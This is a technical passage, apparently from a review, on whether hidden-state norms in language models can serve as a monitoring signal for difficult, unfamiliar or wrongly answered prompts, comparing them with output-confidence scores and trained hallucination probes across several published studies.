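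The effect of token frequency may also weaken with depth. *How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) fitted a Gaussian distribution to the hidden states at each layer of BERT and two similar models, then scored every token in 5,000 new sentences by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre. In the lower layers this score depended strongly on frequency, with common tokens near the centre and rare ones farther out. The relation faded in the upper layers, and in one model it disappeared. The raw norm may behave differently, because it measures distance from zero and not from an average. Even so, an upper layer is probably the safer place to look for a signal that doesn't mainly reflect token frequency.

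An overseer could correct for frequency by subtracting the average log norm of the same token at the same layer. For Llama 3 8B, with 128,256 tokens and 32 layers, this requires about 4.1 million averages. They are easy to store, but a token that occurs only twice in the reference text gives a poor average, and the correction matters most for rare tokens. A straight line fitted to log norm against log frequency would need only two numbers per layer. However, fitting it would require token frequencies from the model's training text, which developers often keep private, and the relation may not be linear.

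Subtracting each token's usual norm to correct for frequency can also remove the uncertainty signal. Suppose a model was trained on little text about a rare disease, and the names of the proteins involved produce hidden states with large norms. The norms may be large because the names are rare, which is the effect the correction is meant to remove, or because the model has learned little about the subject, which is what the overseer wants to detect. Rare names and poorly learned subjects occur together in ordinary text, so reference averages cannot separate their effects.

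Matched sentences can partly separate the effect of word frequency from that of odd content, because they keep most of the words the same and change whether they fit together. Li, Zhu and colleagues took sentence pairs from psychology experiments, which typically control for word frequency, and added others generated from templates. In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, grammatical errors raised the distance score starting at earlier layers than errors of meaning did, such as cats that refuse to "bake" their food. Sentences that were merely implausible, such as one in which a customer serves a waitress, did not raise it at any of the middle layers. Distance can therefore respond to more than rare vocabulary, but it misses some odd content. Nobody can build such pairs for every prompt at runtime, so this method can test a norm monitor but cannot correct its readings.

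### Length

An overseer usually wants one verdict per prompt or answer, so it has to combine the norms of many tokens. Adding them up gives longer texts higher scores. If each token has a norm of 12, ten tokens total 120 and a hundred total 1,200. A long, routine contract would therefore look more unusual than a short line of nonsense. Li, Zhu and colleagues scored sentences by adding up token scores, but this did little harm because they compared sentences of nearly equal length.

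Averaging over tokens removes this growth but dilutes local signals. If one token has a norm of 30 and nine others have norms of 12, the average is 13.8, visibly above 12. With 99 others, the average is only 12.2. Including the first token in the average makes short prompts look extreme, because that token makes up more of them. With the rough LLaMA2-7B figures of 2,622 for one massive activation and 12.8 for ordinary norms, the average would be about 274 for a ten-token prompt and about 15 for a thousand-token prompt.

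Taking the largest norm keeps local signals visible, but a longer text has more chances to produce a large value by accident. Suppose the calibrated scores follow a bell curve and the alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, which about one ordinary token in 740 exceeds. If tokens were independent, 1% of ten-token texts, 13% of hundred-token texts and 74% of thousand-token texts would trigger at least one false alarm. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real rates would differ, but the threshold would still have to rise with length. An overseer could set separate thresholds for short, medium and long texts, but would need enough reference text of each kind.

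Correcting for length, like correcting for frequency, can remove useful information. A model may reason at length because the problem is hard, and comparing its answer only with other long answers would hide that difficulty.

### Designs that control the norm

Some developers now try to stop the norm from growing, because growth weakens the later layers. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) discusses nGPT, a design that rescales the hidden state to length 1 after every update. This removes the norm's growth with depth and any signal the norm could carry.

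Their own design, anGPT, replaces much of this exact rescaling with multiplication by fixed constants, which works because the norms of high-dimensional random vectors vary so little. To the extent that a constant can replace the measured norm, the norm carries little information about the particular input and is less useful for monitoring. In a test with half-billion-parameter models, anGPT prevented most of the norm's growth with depth and trained about 40% faster than a comparable standard model. Developers would therefore have a commercial reason to adopt such designs, even if doing so weakened the norm as a signal.

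NAG, a design by Figliolia and Millidge, holds the direction of the hidden state at a fixed length and stores the accumulated norm as a separate number. Layers update the direction without using the norm. In an 18-layer model, this made the residual norm about 120 times smaller than in the standard version. At the end, the model compares the direction with each token's embedding and multiplies the resulting scores by the stored number. A larger norm therefore sharpens the prediction, as in an image classifier, whereas a larger norm from GPT-2's entropy neurons flattens it. Someone moving a monitor from GPT-2 to NAG might have to reverse its rule for interpreting the norm. The stored number would probably add little information beyond the output probabilities, because it affects the prediction only by sharpening or flattening it.

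### Two prompts compared

Suppose an overseer wants to know which of two prompts is less familiar to a model. Prompt A is "Why is the sea in the box?", which has eight tokens, all common but oddly combined. Prompt B is a sensible 40-token question about enzyme chemistry with many rare terms. At layer 20, the first token of each prompt has a norm of 1,000 because of massive activations. The remaining tokens have an average norm of 21 in A and 24 in B. All the numbers here are invented.

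| Reading at layer 20 | A | B | Higher reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over all tokens | 1,147 | 1,936 | B |
| Average over all tokens | 143 | 48 | A |
| Average without the first token | 21 | 24 | B |
| Same average, minus the usual norm of the same tokens | +2 | −0.5 | A |

The total is larger for B mainly because B is longer. The average per token is larger for A, but only because the first token makes up an eighth of A and a fortieth of B. Without the first token, the average is larger for B.

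Both readings come from the same layer, so correcting for depth doesn't change how the prompts rank, but it affects which prompts the overseer flags. An overseer who set a threshold of 15 based on layer 10, where norms average 12, would flag both. A threshold of 23 based on layer 20, where norms average 20, would flag only B.

After the correction for token frequency, B no longer looks unusual. The tokens in A usually have an average norm of 19 at this layer, and those in B 24.5, so A is now the prompt with a higher norm than its tokens would predict. But A's excess is only 2, averaged over seven tokens. If single tokens vary around their usual norm with a standard deviation of 4, an average over seven has a standard error of about 1.5, so an excess of 2 is within ordinary variation, and neither prompt stands out after all the corrections.

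That is a reasonable conclusion if the overseer is looking for strange combinations of ordinary words. But if the concern is subjects that were rare in the model's training data, the uncorrected average, which flagged the enzyme question, may have been the better guide. Finding out which measure predicts wrong answers would require grading the model's answers to many such prompts.

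## Do norms track difficulty and unfamiliarity in language models?

Zhang and colleagues found that in several open language models, hidden states tend to have larger norms when the model reasons step by step and at tokens where the next word is hard to predict. They propose the norm as a measure of how intensely a model is reasoning. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that the last hidden state becomes sparser on difficult or unfamiliar prompts, meaning that fewer of its entries account for most of its squared norm. These patterns are clear in averages over many tokens or prompts, but they are much weaker guides to a single prompt. Whether a large norm goes with a right or a wrong answer also depends on the kind of question.

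### Why reasoning might lengthen a hidden state

Zhang and colleagues had models answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, once with written-out reasoning and once directly. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer and looked for features that were more active in the reasoned answers, which they call reasoning features. Let $z_i$ be the activation of feature $i$, the number that multiplies its direction in the autoencoder's sum. If the directions have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another, Pythagoras' theorem gives

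$$\|h\|^2 \approx \sum_i z_i^2.$$

A hidden state with two active features of strength 6 and 8 has a norm of 10. If reasoning activates a third feature with strength 5, the norm rises to 11.2.

Their theorem applies this to averages. Let $\bar h_{\text{think}}$ be the average hidden state over a reasoned answer and $\bar h_{\text{direct}}$ the average over a direct one. The theorem assumes that the two share a common part, that reasoning adds a component almost at right angles to it, and that separate features represent the two parts. The total increase $S$ in the activation of the reasoning features then obeys

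$$c_1\sqrt{\Delta - \epsilon} \;\le\; S \;\le\; c_2\sqrt{\Delta + \epsilon}, \qquad \Delta = \|\bar h_{\text{think}}\|^2 - \|\bar h_{\text{direct}}\|^2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants and $\epsilon$ collects the autoencoder's errors.

Zhang and colleagues found that the right-angle assumption was close to true in the late layers of two models. The common and reasoning parts had lengths of about 186 and 117, with a cosine of only 0.057 between them. Together they give an average hidden state of length 225. The autoencoder's reconstruction errors, which averaged 8.7%, are more of a problem. If that figure is a share of the hidden state's length, the theorem's formula gives an $\epsilon$ of about 16,800, while $\Delta$ is only about 16,100. The lower bound then contains the square root of a negative number, so it provides no guarantee.

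The measurements are better evidence than the theorem, which would not let an overseer infer reasoning from a large norm even with a perfect autoencoder. Any component added at right angles to the common part lengthens the hidden state, and a switch from English to computer code might add one. Zhang and colleagues accept that a token can have a large norm for reasons unrelated to their reasoning features. The theorem also concerns the length of an average vector, whereas a monitor measures the lengths of individual vectors.

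### Correlations across layers and across tokens

Zhang and colleagues measured Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and equal 1 when the rankings are identical. In three Qwen3 models and one Llama model, the norm correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 with the activation of reasoning features and at 0.52 to 0.67 with output entropy.

The higher figures come from comparing readings across all layers, and both quantities rise with depth. Any two quantities that grow from layer to layer will correlate strongly in such a comparison, even if they are inversely related within each layer. Suppose two tokens pass through four layers, with both the norm and the reasoning activation increasing sharply at each layer, but within every layer the token with the larger norm has the weaker reasoning activation. The Spearman correlation over all eight readings is still 0.90. Comparing tokens within one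 layer would avoid this problem and be closer to what a monitor does.

The correlation with output entropy is more informative. It uses only the last quarter of the layers, and a token's output entropy is the same at every layer, so growth in norms with depth cannot produce the correlation by itself. If both quantities followed bell curves, correlations of 0.52 to 0.67 would mean that the token with the larger norm has the higher output entropy in 68% to 74% of pairs. The correlation is positive, the opposite of the sign in ordinary image classifiers, which is consistent with the damping effect of entropy neurons.

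It is less clear what the correlation reflects. At layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, the tokens with large norms included "if", "then", "so" and "but". These are common words, so rarity doesn't explain their norms. Many continuations can follow "but" whether or not the problem is hard, so if "but" always has a large norm, the norm will correlate with output entropy without carrying any information about the particular problem. In five sample answers, Zhang and colleagues saw large norms on different words in different problems, which suggests that word identity is not the whole explanation. Subtracting each token's usual norm would be a better test. Which tokens have large norms also depends on the layer. At layer 75 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they were mostly mathematical symbols and fragments of formatting, and connecting words became prominent only in the last few layers.

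The model already computes the probabilities that determine output entropy, so a norm that correlates with this entropy may not give an overseer any new information. Zhang and colleagues compare the norm with an entropy calculated from the hidden state at each layer. This layer entropy had a correlation of −0.23 to −0.35 with the final output entropy. The negative sign is strange, since a late layer's prediction should resemble the final one. It probably arises because their formula multiplies the hidden state by the output matrix without normalising it first. A hidden state with a larger norm then produces more spread-out logits and a lower calculated entropy, so layer entropy partly tracks the norm with its sign reversed. Comparing the norm with layer entropy is therefore a poor test of whether the norm adds information beyond the output probabilities.

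### Shrinking the longest hidden states

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model depends on its long hidden states by shrinking them to a tenth of their length in the last quarter of the layers. For comparison, they shrank the same share of hidden states chosen at random. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy, in percent, on AIME (a demanding mathematics competition for US school students), GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

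| Share shrunk in each layer | Hidden states chosen | AIME | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.8 | 95.9 | 54.7 |
| 0.5% | Longest | 45.0 | 91.7 | 35.5 |
| 0.5% | Random | 53.3 | 94.2 | 50.6 |
| 1% | Longest | 25.0 | 83.8 | 11.8 |
| 1% | Random | 33.3 | 89.5 | 41.8 |
| 5% | Longest | 1.7 | 45.0 | 1.1 |
| 5% | Random | 5.0 | 75.6 | 13.6 |

Shrinking the longest hidden states reduced accuracy more than shrinking random ones in every case. When 1% of hidden states were shrunk, the gap was only five of 60 problems on AIME, but 30 percentage points on GPQA. The effect was weaker in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. Its GPQA accuracy was 47.6% after shrinking the longest 1% of hidden states and 48.6% after shrinking a random 1%.

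Because each layer normalises its input, shrinking a hidden state mainly gives later updates more weight, so the experiment does not quite test the effect of length. An update at right angles that would have turned the hidden state by 5.7 degrees now turns it by 45. New updates can then overwhelm the information from earlier layers, and the results show that the model depends on that information more at tokens with large norms.

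Some of the damage may come from shrinking massive activations, which models can depend on heavily, as LLaMA2-7B does. The procedure shrinks every hidden state above the threshold, including the first token's, whose enormous norm has little to do with reasoning. Randomly selecting 1% of hidden states would include the first token in at least one of the nine affected layers only about 9% of the time. But a text contains only a few tokens with massive activations, so shrinking 0.5% of hidden states should already produce most of their effect. On GSM8K, the gap between shrinking the longest hidden states and shrinking random ones grew from 2.4 points at 0.5% to 30.6 points at 5%. Other tokens with large norms therefore probably matter too, which a repeat that spared the massive activations could confirm.

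A token can be important to an answer without indicating that the answer is doubtful. Shrinking hidden states with large norms also ruined performance on GSM8K, where the unmodified model gets 96% of the problems right.

### Choosing between answers by their norms

Another experiment is closer to monitoring because it measures the norms without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues generated eight answers to each question and selected the one with the highest norm score. On the 2024 AIME problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from an average of 60.0% to 66.7%, or two more problems out of 30. The rise on MMLU-Pro, from 67.9% to 71.4%, is more reliable because that test has over 12,000 questions. Across seven models and seven reasoning tests, the selected answers were more accurate than the average answer in 48 of 49 combinations and tied in the other.

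The average of eight answers is a weak baseline, however. Zhang and colleagues also tested DeepConf, which relies on the model's confidence in its own tokens. With Qwen3-4B, a version that weights answers by confidence scored 89.8% on a collection of varied reasoning tasks, compared with 87.2% for the norm-based method. On MMLU-Pro, the same version scored 61.1%, well below the norm-based method and below the average answer. They did not test a plain majority vote or a rule that picks the longest answer.

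Choosing the longest answer would be a useful comparison, because one version of the norm score adds up the norms of all tokens and so favours long answers. Total norms were also two to three times larger on AIME and GPQA than on the grade-school tests, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to longer reasoning. But length can't fully explain why selecting answers by norm works. Another version of the score counts unusually large norms and divides by the number of tokens, and selecting by it was about equally effective.

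Large norms can go with uncertainty and still identify better answers, because uncertainty about the next token differs from uncertainty about the final answer. Suppose a model misreads a condition in a problem and continues to a wrong number without reconsidering. In another attempt, it reaches the same point, writes "but", considers two cases and corrects the mistake. The second attempt contains more tokens at which several continuations were plausible, and it is also more likely to be right.

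Zhang and colleagues offer a complementary explanation based on training. Hard-to-predict tokens produce larger updates, which may gradually lengthen the hidden states at those tokens. A large norm would then indicate a difficult kind of step that the model has been trained on. Their derivation leaves out the final normalisation, although Haas and colleagues' work on image classifiers shows how training can lengthen vectors even when the loss does not depend on their length. If this explanation is right, the norm would be a poor novelty detector, because training would have produced no such updates for a truly unfamiliar step.

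They also borrow an idea from image classifiers, that important tokens need clearly separated logits and therefore hidden states with larger norms. This fits their own data poorly, because clearly separated logits mean low output entropy and they found that large norms go with high output entropy.

Selecting by norm mostly lowered accuracy on factual questions. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 28.8% to 26.8% on NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions, and from 46.1% to 44.3% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The Llama model's accuracy fell from 23.2% to 22.1% on NQ-Open but rose slightly on TruthfulQA. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to overthinking, in which the model tries to derive a fact it should recall. Two of their other methods, which change the model's processing to intensify its reasoning, reduced Qwen3-4B's NQ-Open accuracy further,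 to about 25.2%.

The loss from selection is more relevant to an overseer than those from the other two methods, because selection does not alter any answer. It suggests that among several answers to the same factual question, the one with the highest norm score is slightly more likely to be wrong, whereas on a mathematics problem it is more likely to be right. A monitor would have to identify the kind of question before interpreting the norm, which makes the condition of stable direction harder to meet.

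### Fixed and adaptive thresholds

Another of these methods reruns a layer whenever the norm of its hidden state is unusually large. By default, the threshold adapts to the answer in progress:

$$\text{threshold} = Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1),$$

where a quarter of the norms so far lie below $Q_1$ and a quarter lie above $Q_3$. If $Q_1$ is 180 and $Q_3$ is 220, the threshold is 280. With this rule, Qwen3-4B solved 70.0% of the 2024 AIME problems, up from 60.0% without any intervention. With a fixed threshold, set at the average norm on MMLU-Pro, it solved 23.3%.

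Zhang and colleagues conclude that the threshold has to adapt to each answer, but the two thresholds also differ in strictness. If norms follow a bell curve, the adaptive rule flags about 0.35% of tokens, while a threshold at the average flags half of them, even on MMLU-Pro itself. Lowering the adaptive rule's multiplier from 1.5 to 0.5, which would flag about 9% of tokens, reduced accuracy to 36.7%. Much of the collapse may therefore come from intervening too often. Isolating the benefit of adapting would require comparing the adaptive rule with a fixed threshold that flags equally few tokens on MMLU-Pro.

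A fixed threshold may still be unreliable, because norm statistics vary with the type of task as well as its difficulty. Spikes in the norms were rarer but larger on mathematics tests than on knowledge tests. The average spike was highest on the grade-school tests, so a monitor that used spike height to measure difficulty would rate grade-school arithmetic as harder than graduate-level science. The ratio between last-layer and first-layer norms tracked difficulty more closely. It was highest on AIME and GPQA and lowest on the two grade-school tests, though Zhang and colleagues compared only six groups of problems.

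An adaptive threshold has a different drawback. It compares each token only with others in the same answer, so it can find the steps that stand out within an answer but can't show an overseer which of two answers was harder for the model. Suppose an answer is difficult throughout, with $Q_1$ at 390 and $Q_3$ at 410. The threshold is then 440, and the monitor may flag nothing, although a typical norm is twice as large as in the earlier example. Yet an easy 10,000-token answer whose norms follow a bell curve would get about 35 flags.

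### Sparser hidden states on harder prompts

Jin and colleagues looked at the shape of the last hidden state, at the final token of the prompt. Their main measure, Top-k Energy, is the share of the squared norm held by the largest k% of the entries:

$$E_k(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in T_k} h_i^2}{\sum_i h_i^2},$$

where $T_k$ is the set of those entries. In the toy hidden state $(3, -4, 12)$, the largest entry holds $144/169$, or 85%, of the energy. Multiplying the vector by ten leaves this share unchanged. The vector $(7.5, 7.5, 7.5)$ has almost the same norm, 13, but each entry holds only a third of the energy. A norm monitor could not distinguish these two vectors, while Top-k Energy separates them clearly.

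They made prompts harder in four ways:

- They moved from level 1 to level 5 of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems graded by difficulty.
- They added plausible wrong options to MMLU-Pro questions, going from ten options to 15 and then 20.
- They gave the model a statement that contradicted what it had learned, such as one that called an ordinary programming variable a "random variable".
- They placed the same question after longer background texts, from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

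Top-k Energy rose with difficulty in all four cases, across several Qwen and Llama models. Some changes were small. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, contradictory statements raised the share held by the top 10% of entries by only 0.010.

Extra options and background also make a prompt longer, and length might affect the last hidden state regardless of difficulty. But length can't explain the results of another experiment, in which Jin and colleagues put different short texts before simple questions, such as one about the colour of mangoes. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top 5% of entries held 57% of the energy after a related sentence, 58% after an irrelevant one, 60% after a false one and 76% after a single random word, such as "Promotion". The random word made the prompt shorter than a sentence would and barely made the question harder, so the measure seems to respond strongly to odd formatting.

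These results do not show whether the norm rises or falls, because a hidden state can become sparser either way. If the toy hidden state changes from $(3, -4, 12)$ to $(3, -4, 24)$, it becomes sparser and longer. If it changes to $(1, -1, 12)$, it becomes sparser and slightly shorter. Sparser hidden states on hard prompts are therefore consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding of longer hidden states, but do not confirm it.

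Jin and colleagues may not have been able to observe a change in the norm. Their figures suggest that they read the hidden state after the final normalisation, at least in the models they trained themselves. In one such model, with 1,024 entries per hidden state, the L1 norm was between 816.9 and 818.3 for every kind of question. RMSNorm with $\gamma$ at 1 makes the squares of the entries average 1. If the entries also follow a bell curve around zero, the expected L1 norm is $0.798 \times 1024 \approx 817$. The same normalisation fixes the L2 norm at about 32 whatever the prompt.

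### Does familiarity make hidden states denser?

To explain the pattern, Jin and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on artificial facts. Each fact linked two entities by a relation, and some facts followed from others by rules. The easiest test questions were about facts from the training data. The rest were about unseen facts that the model could deduce, either by rules with three or more steps or by rules with one or two.

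In the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, sparsity was higher on tasks where accuracy was lower. After 2,500 training steps, the top 10% of entries held 45.7% of the energy on memorised facts (81% accuracy), 45.9% on the long deductions (63%) and 46.2% on the short ones (38%). During training, the share held by the top 5% of entries rose from 27.5% to about 31.8% in the first 1,300 steps, then fell to 27.8% by step 5,000. Jin and colleagues infer that a model first relies on a few coordinates and then spreads what it has learned over many. The activations for an unfamiliar input would not benefit from this spreading and would stay sparse.

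The evidence for this account is mixed. The untrained model's hidden states were as dense as the trained model's, so a dense hidden state does not by itself indicate familiarity. The mathematical explanation attributes the early rise in sparsity to weight decay, but these models were trained without it.

The short deductions were also hard for a reason unrelated to familiarity. Short rules are easy to satisfy, so a question often had several valid answers. In the smaller models, these ambiguous questions always produced the sparsest hidden states, but memorised facts did not produce the densest. This would make sense if sparsity reflected competition between possible answers, in which case it would be closer to output entropy than to novelty.

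### Why a strong trend can give a weak detector

On MATH-500, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of −0.915 with Top-10% Energy and 0.897 with the L1 norm. These correlations appear to use averages for the five difficulty levels rather than results for individual problems. Five points give an imprecise estimate, and a standard 95% interval for a correlation of magnitude 0.915 runs from about 0.17 to 0.99.

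Correlations across individual problems are much weaker. Jin and colleagues used 10,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, which rates each problem's difficulty. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report a p-value below $10^{-119}$, the probability of a correlation at least that strong arising by chance if there were no real one. With that many problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce that p-value. For two smaller models, they give the correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy itself, which was 0.130 in the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.271 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. At layer 8 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was −0.089, so the sign depends on the layer.

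If both quantities followed bell curves, the harder of two problems would have the sparser hidden state 54% of the time at a correlation of 0.130 and 59% of the time at 0.271, compared with 50% by chance. The difficulty rating is also the same for every model, so a signal that predicts it may not predict which problems a particular model will get wrong.

Jin and colleagues note that the change may be weak or noisy in individual samples and becomes stable after averaging. An invented example shows how much variation averaging can hide. Suppose the average Top-10% Energy is 0.60 at difficulty level 1 and rises by 0.01 per level to 0.64 at level 5. Within each level, individual problems vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 100 problems per level, the standard error of each average is only 0.005, so the upward trend is easy to see.

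| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Typical correlation between level and group average | 0.94 |
| Correlation between level and single problems | 0.27 |
| AUROC for telling level 5 from level 1 | 0.71 |
| AUROC for telling level 4 from level 3 | 0.56 |
| Share of level 5 flagged, with 5% false alarms on level 1 | 20% |

A larger dataset would bring the correlation between group averages closer to 1 and make the p-value smaller, but the other figures in the table would stay the same. They depend on the spread between single problems, which more data doesn't reduce. To judge a detector, an overseer needs to know how much individual readings overlap, which the average norms that Zhang and colleagues report for whole tests don't show either.

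Averages can still be useful when nobody needs to judge each input separately. Jin and colleagues used sparsity to choose worked examples about as difficult as the question, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 to 76.6%, compared with 75.2% for an existing method, a gain of seven problems out of 500. An overseer could also compare batches of prompts over time. With the invented figures above, the average over 1,000 prompts has an error of about 0.0016, so a rise of one difficulty level would stand out. The overseer would know that the prompts had changed but would need another way to find the difficult ones.

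## How norms compare with other signals of wrong answers and out-of-scope requests

Leading language models often guess when they do not know a fact, though the rate varies widely between models. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), a firm that tests models, found in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...", Artificial Analysis (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model that knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and guesses on 59% of the rest would give about 24 wrong answers, so 28% of its answers would be wrong. At a guessing rate of 4%, less than 3% would be wrong. A guess can read just like a known fact, so an overseer needs some other signal to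 tell them apart.

The norm deserves a place among these signals only if it catches something that its main competitors, output probabilities and trained probes, miss.

### Changes from layer to layer

Chain-of-Embedding, a detector from 2024, comes close to using a norm. It measures how far a hidden state moves from one layer to the next and how much it turns, then combines the two into one score without any labels. If the hidden state has length $a$ before a layer and $b$ after it, and turns through an angle $\theta$, the distance it moves is

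$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 - 2ab\cos\theta}.$$

The score therefore depends on both norm and direction. A hidden state that grows from length 10 to 12 without changing direction moves by 2, while one that turns by 90 degrees and keeps its length of 10 moves by 14.1.

The method assumes that correct answers go with larger movements and smaller turns. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) plotted both features on new datasets and found that the pattern differed between two models. Right and wrong answers also overlapped heavily. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers from two Llama models on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and science questions (SciQ). CoE-R and CoE-C combine the movement and the turning angle in different ways. Perplexity is calculated on the answer.

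| Score | TriviaQA, 3B model | TriviaQA, 8B model | SciQ, 3B model | SciQ, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoE-R | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| CoE-C | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Output entropy | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAPLMA, a trained probe | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| SIVR, Srey and colleagues' detector | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On SciQ, reversing the sign of CoE-R would raise the 8B model's AUROC from 0.32 to 0.68 but lower the 3B model's from 0.65 to 0.35. Detection improved consistently when Srey and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the same two features with labels. The features therefore carry information about errors, but a fixed rule for using them loses much of it.

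SIVR combines output entropy with two measures of how much a token's hidden state varies across layers. One is the volume of the spread, which grows with the length of the hidden states, and the other depends only on their directions. A small trained network takes these three numbers as input for every token of the answer. In a false statement that Praia is a city in Portugal, for example, the volume measure spikes at "Portugal". Srey and colleagues report that each of the three features improved the results. This suggests that a measure that depends partly on length can provide useful information beyond output entropy, at least when a network has been trained on labelled answers to use it. On the MMLU exam, however, all 15 scores they compared for the 3B model were close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.53.

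### Benchmarks that give the answer away

High scores on some popular benchmarks have little to do with detecting errors. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on Llama-3.3-70B with six collections of right and wrong answers. It also tested four of the detectors on 11 more models with two of the collections.

In four of the collections, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that compares only the wording of the two answers, without using the model. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the four. Two detectors that read hidden states reached 1.00 there, but they may be detecting differences in wording, since the baseline did about as well. DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when the answers were freely generated.

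The other two collections contain only freely generated answers. HaluBench covers questions from several fields, and RAGTruth covers answers that should stick to documents supplied with the question. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Detector | Trained on labelled answers | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT, a probe on changes between layers | Yes | 0.91 | 0.47 |
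| SAPLMA, a probe on one layer | Yes | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| MIND | No | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| HaloScope | No | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Average log-probability of the answer | No | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares ten more answers | No | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| INSIDE | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HalluShift | No | 0.31 | 0.52 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that label-free methods perform near chance on freely generated answers, while trained probes work on HaluBench. An AUROC of 0.67 is better than chance, but their wording baseline reached 0.77 on HaluBench, higher than any label-free detector in the table. Wording may therefore explain some, but probably not all, of the probes' success there too.

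The paper says that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its table has two exceptions. PRISM, another supervised detector, scored 0.39, and a probe on how much activations vary across ten sampled answers scored 0.78. If the 0.78 figure is right, detectors that read activations can have some success on RAGTruth, though it is still difficult for them.

None of the 22 detectors is a plain norm. DRIFT comes closest, since six of its 49,164 inputs are the lengths of the differences between hidden states at four layers. A version of the probe that used only the hidden states, joined end to end, scored the same to two decimal places on HaluBench and RAGTruth. The lengths evidently added little that the probe could not get from the hidden states themselves.

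HalluShift is a better guide to how well a norm might work, because it also reduces the hidden states to a single number and uses no labels. It measures how far the hidden state turns between 60% and 85% of the way through the network, and treats larger turns as signs of error. Its AUROC was 0.31 on HaluBench and 0.43 on TruthfulQA, which means that correct answers tended to have larger turns than wrong ones on both. The probe on activation variance failed in a similar way on one dataset, scoring 0.82 on HaluBench but 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain that wrong answers on TruthfulQA tend to be popular myths, which the model repeats with little variation, while wrong answers elsewhere come from gaps in its knowledge and vary more. A norm that tracked uncertainty could likewise be higher for wrong answers on one dataset and for correct answers on another.

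### A conflicting result on RAGTruth

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four main models, two from the Llama family and two from the Qwen family. It found that detection is quite possible on RAGTruth, where SAPLMA's AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.78 across the four models and perplexity's from 0.62 to 0.74. MIND learns from hidden states without error labels, and its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.84.

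The conflict may come from which model wrote the answers. Li, Fang and colleagues had each model answer the questions itself, then had GPT-4o-mini label the new answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used RAGTruth's existing answers and human expert labels, so Llama-3.3-70B was probably processing text written by other systems. Its hidden states could show whether an answer was unlikely under its own predictions, but not whether the original system was uncertain when writing it. Differences in labelling and choice of layers may also have contributed.

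Neither benchmark shows that detection generally improves with more access to the model. With Llama-3.2-3B, the average AUROC was 0.665 for detectors that used output probabilities, 0.661 for those that saw only the text, and 0.659 for those that used internal states. The best internal detectors scored well above their group's average, with MIND at 0.755, but CCS, which searches without labels for a direction that separates true from false statements, scored only 0.567. A plain norm would belong to the internal group, but it was not among the 16 detectors either.

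### Probes against output confidence

Trained probes are the strongest competitors in *PARALLAX*, but they do not always beat output probabilities. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 TriviaQA questions and compared linear probes with a length-adjusted confidence score based on the answer's token probabilities.

| Model | Parameters | Best probe | Confidence |
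|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

The confidence score beat the probes on all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the probes, which were trained on only about 400 questions at a time and used only one of the first five positions, whereas the confidence score used the whole answer. On the same kind of question, Srey and colleagues found that the probe did slightly worse than output entropy on the 3B model and better on the 8B model. In *OpenHalDet*, SAPLMA beat perplexity on question answering with all four models, but perplexity was clearly better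 on a multilingual test with Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.79 against 0.68. Because either a probe or an output-based score can be the stronger signal, an overseer adding a norm would have to show that it improves on both.

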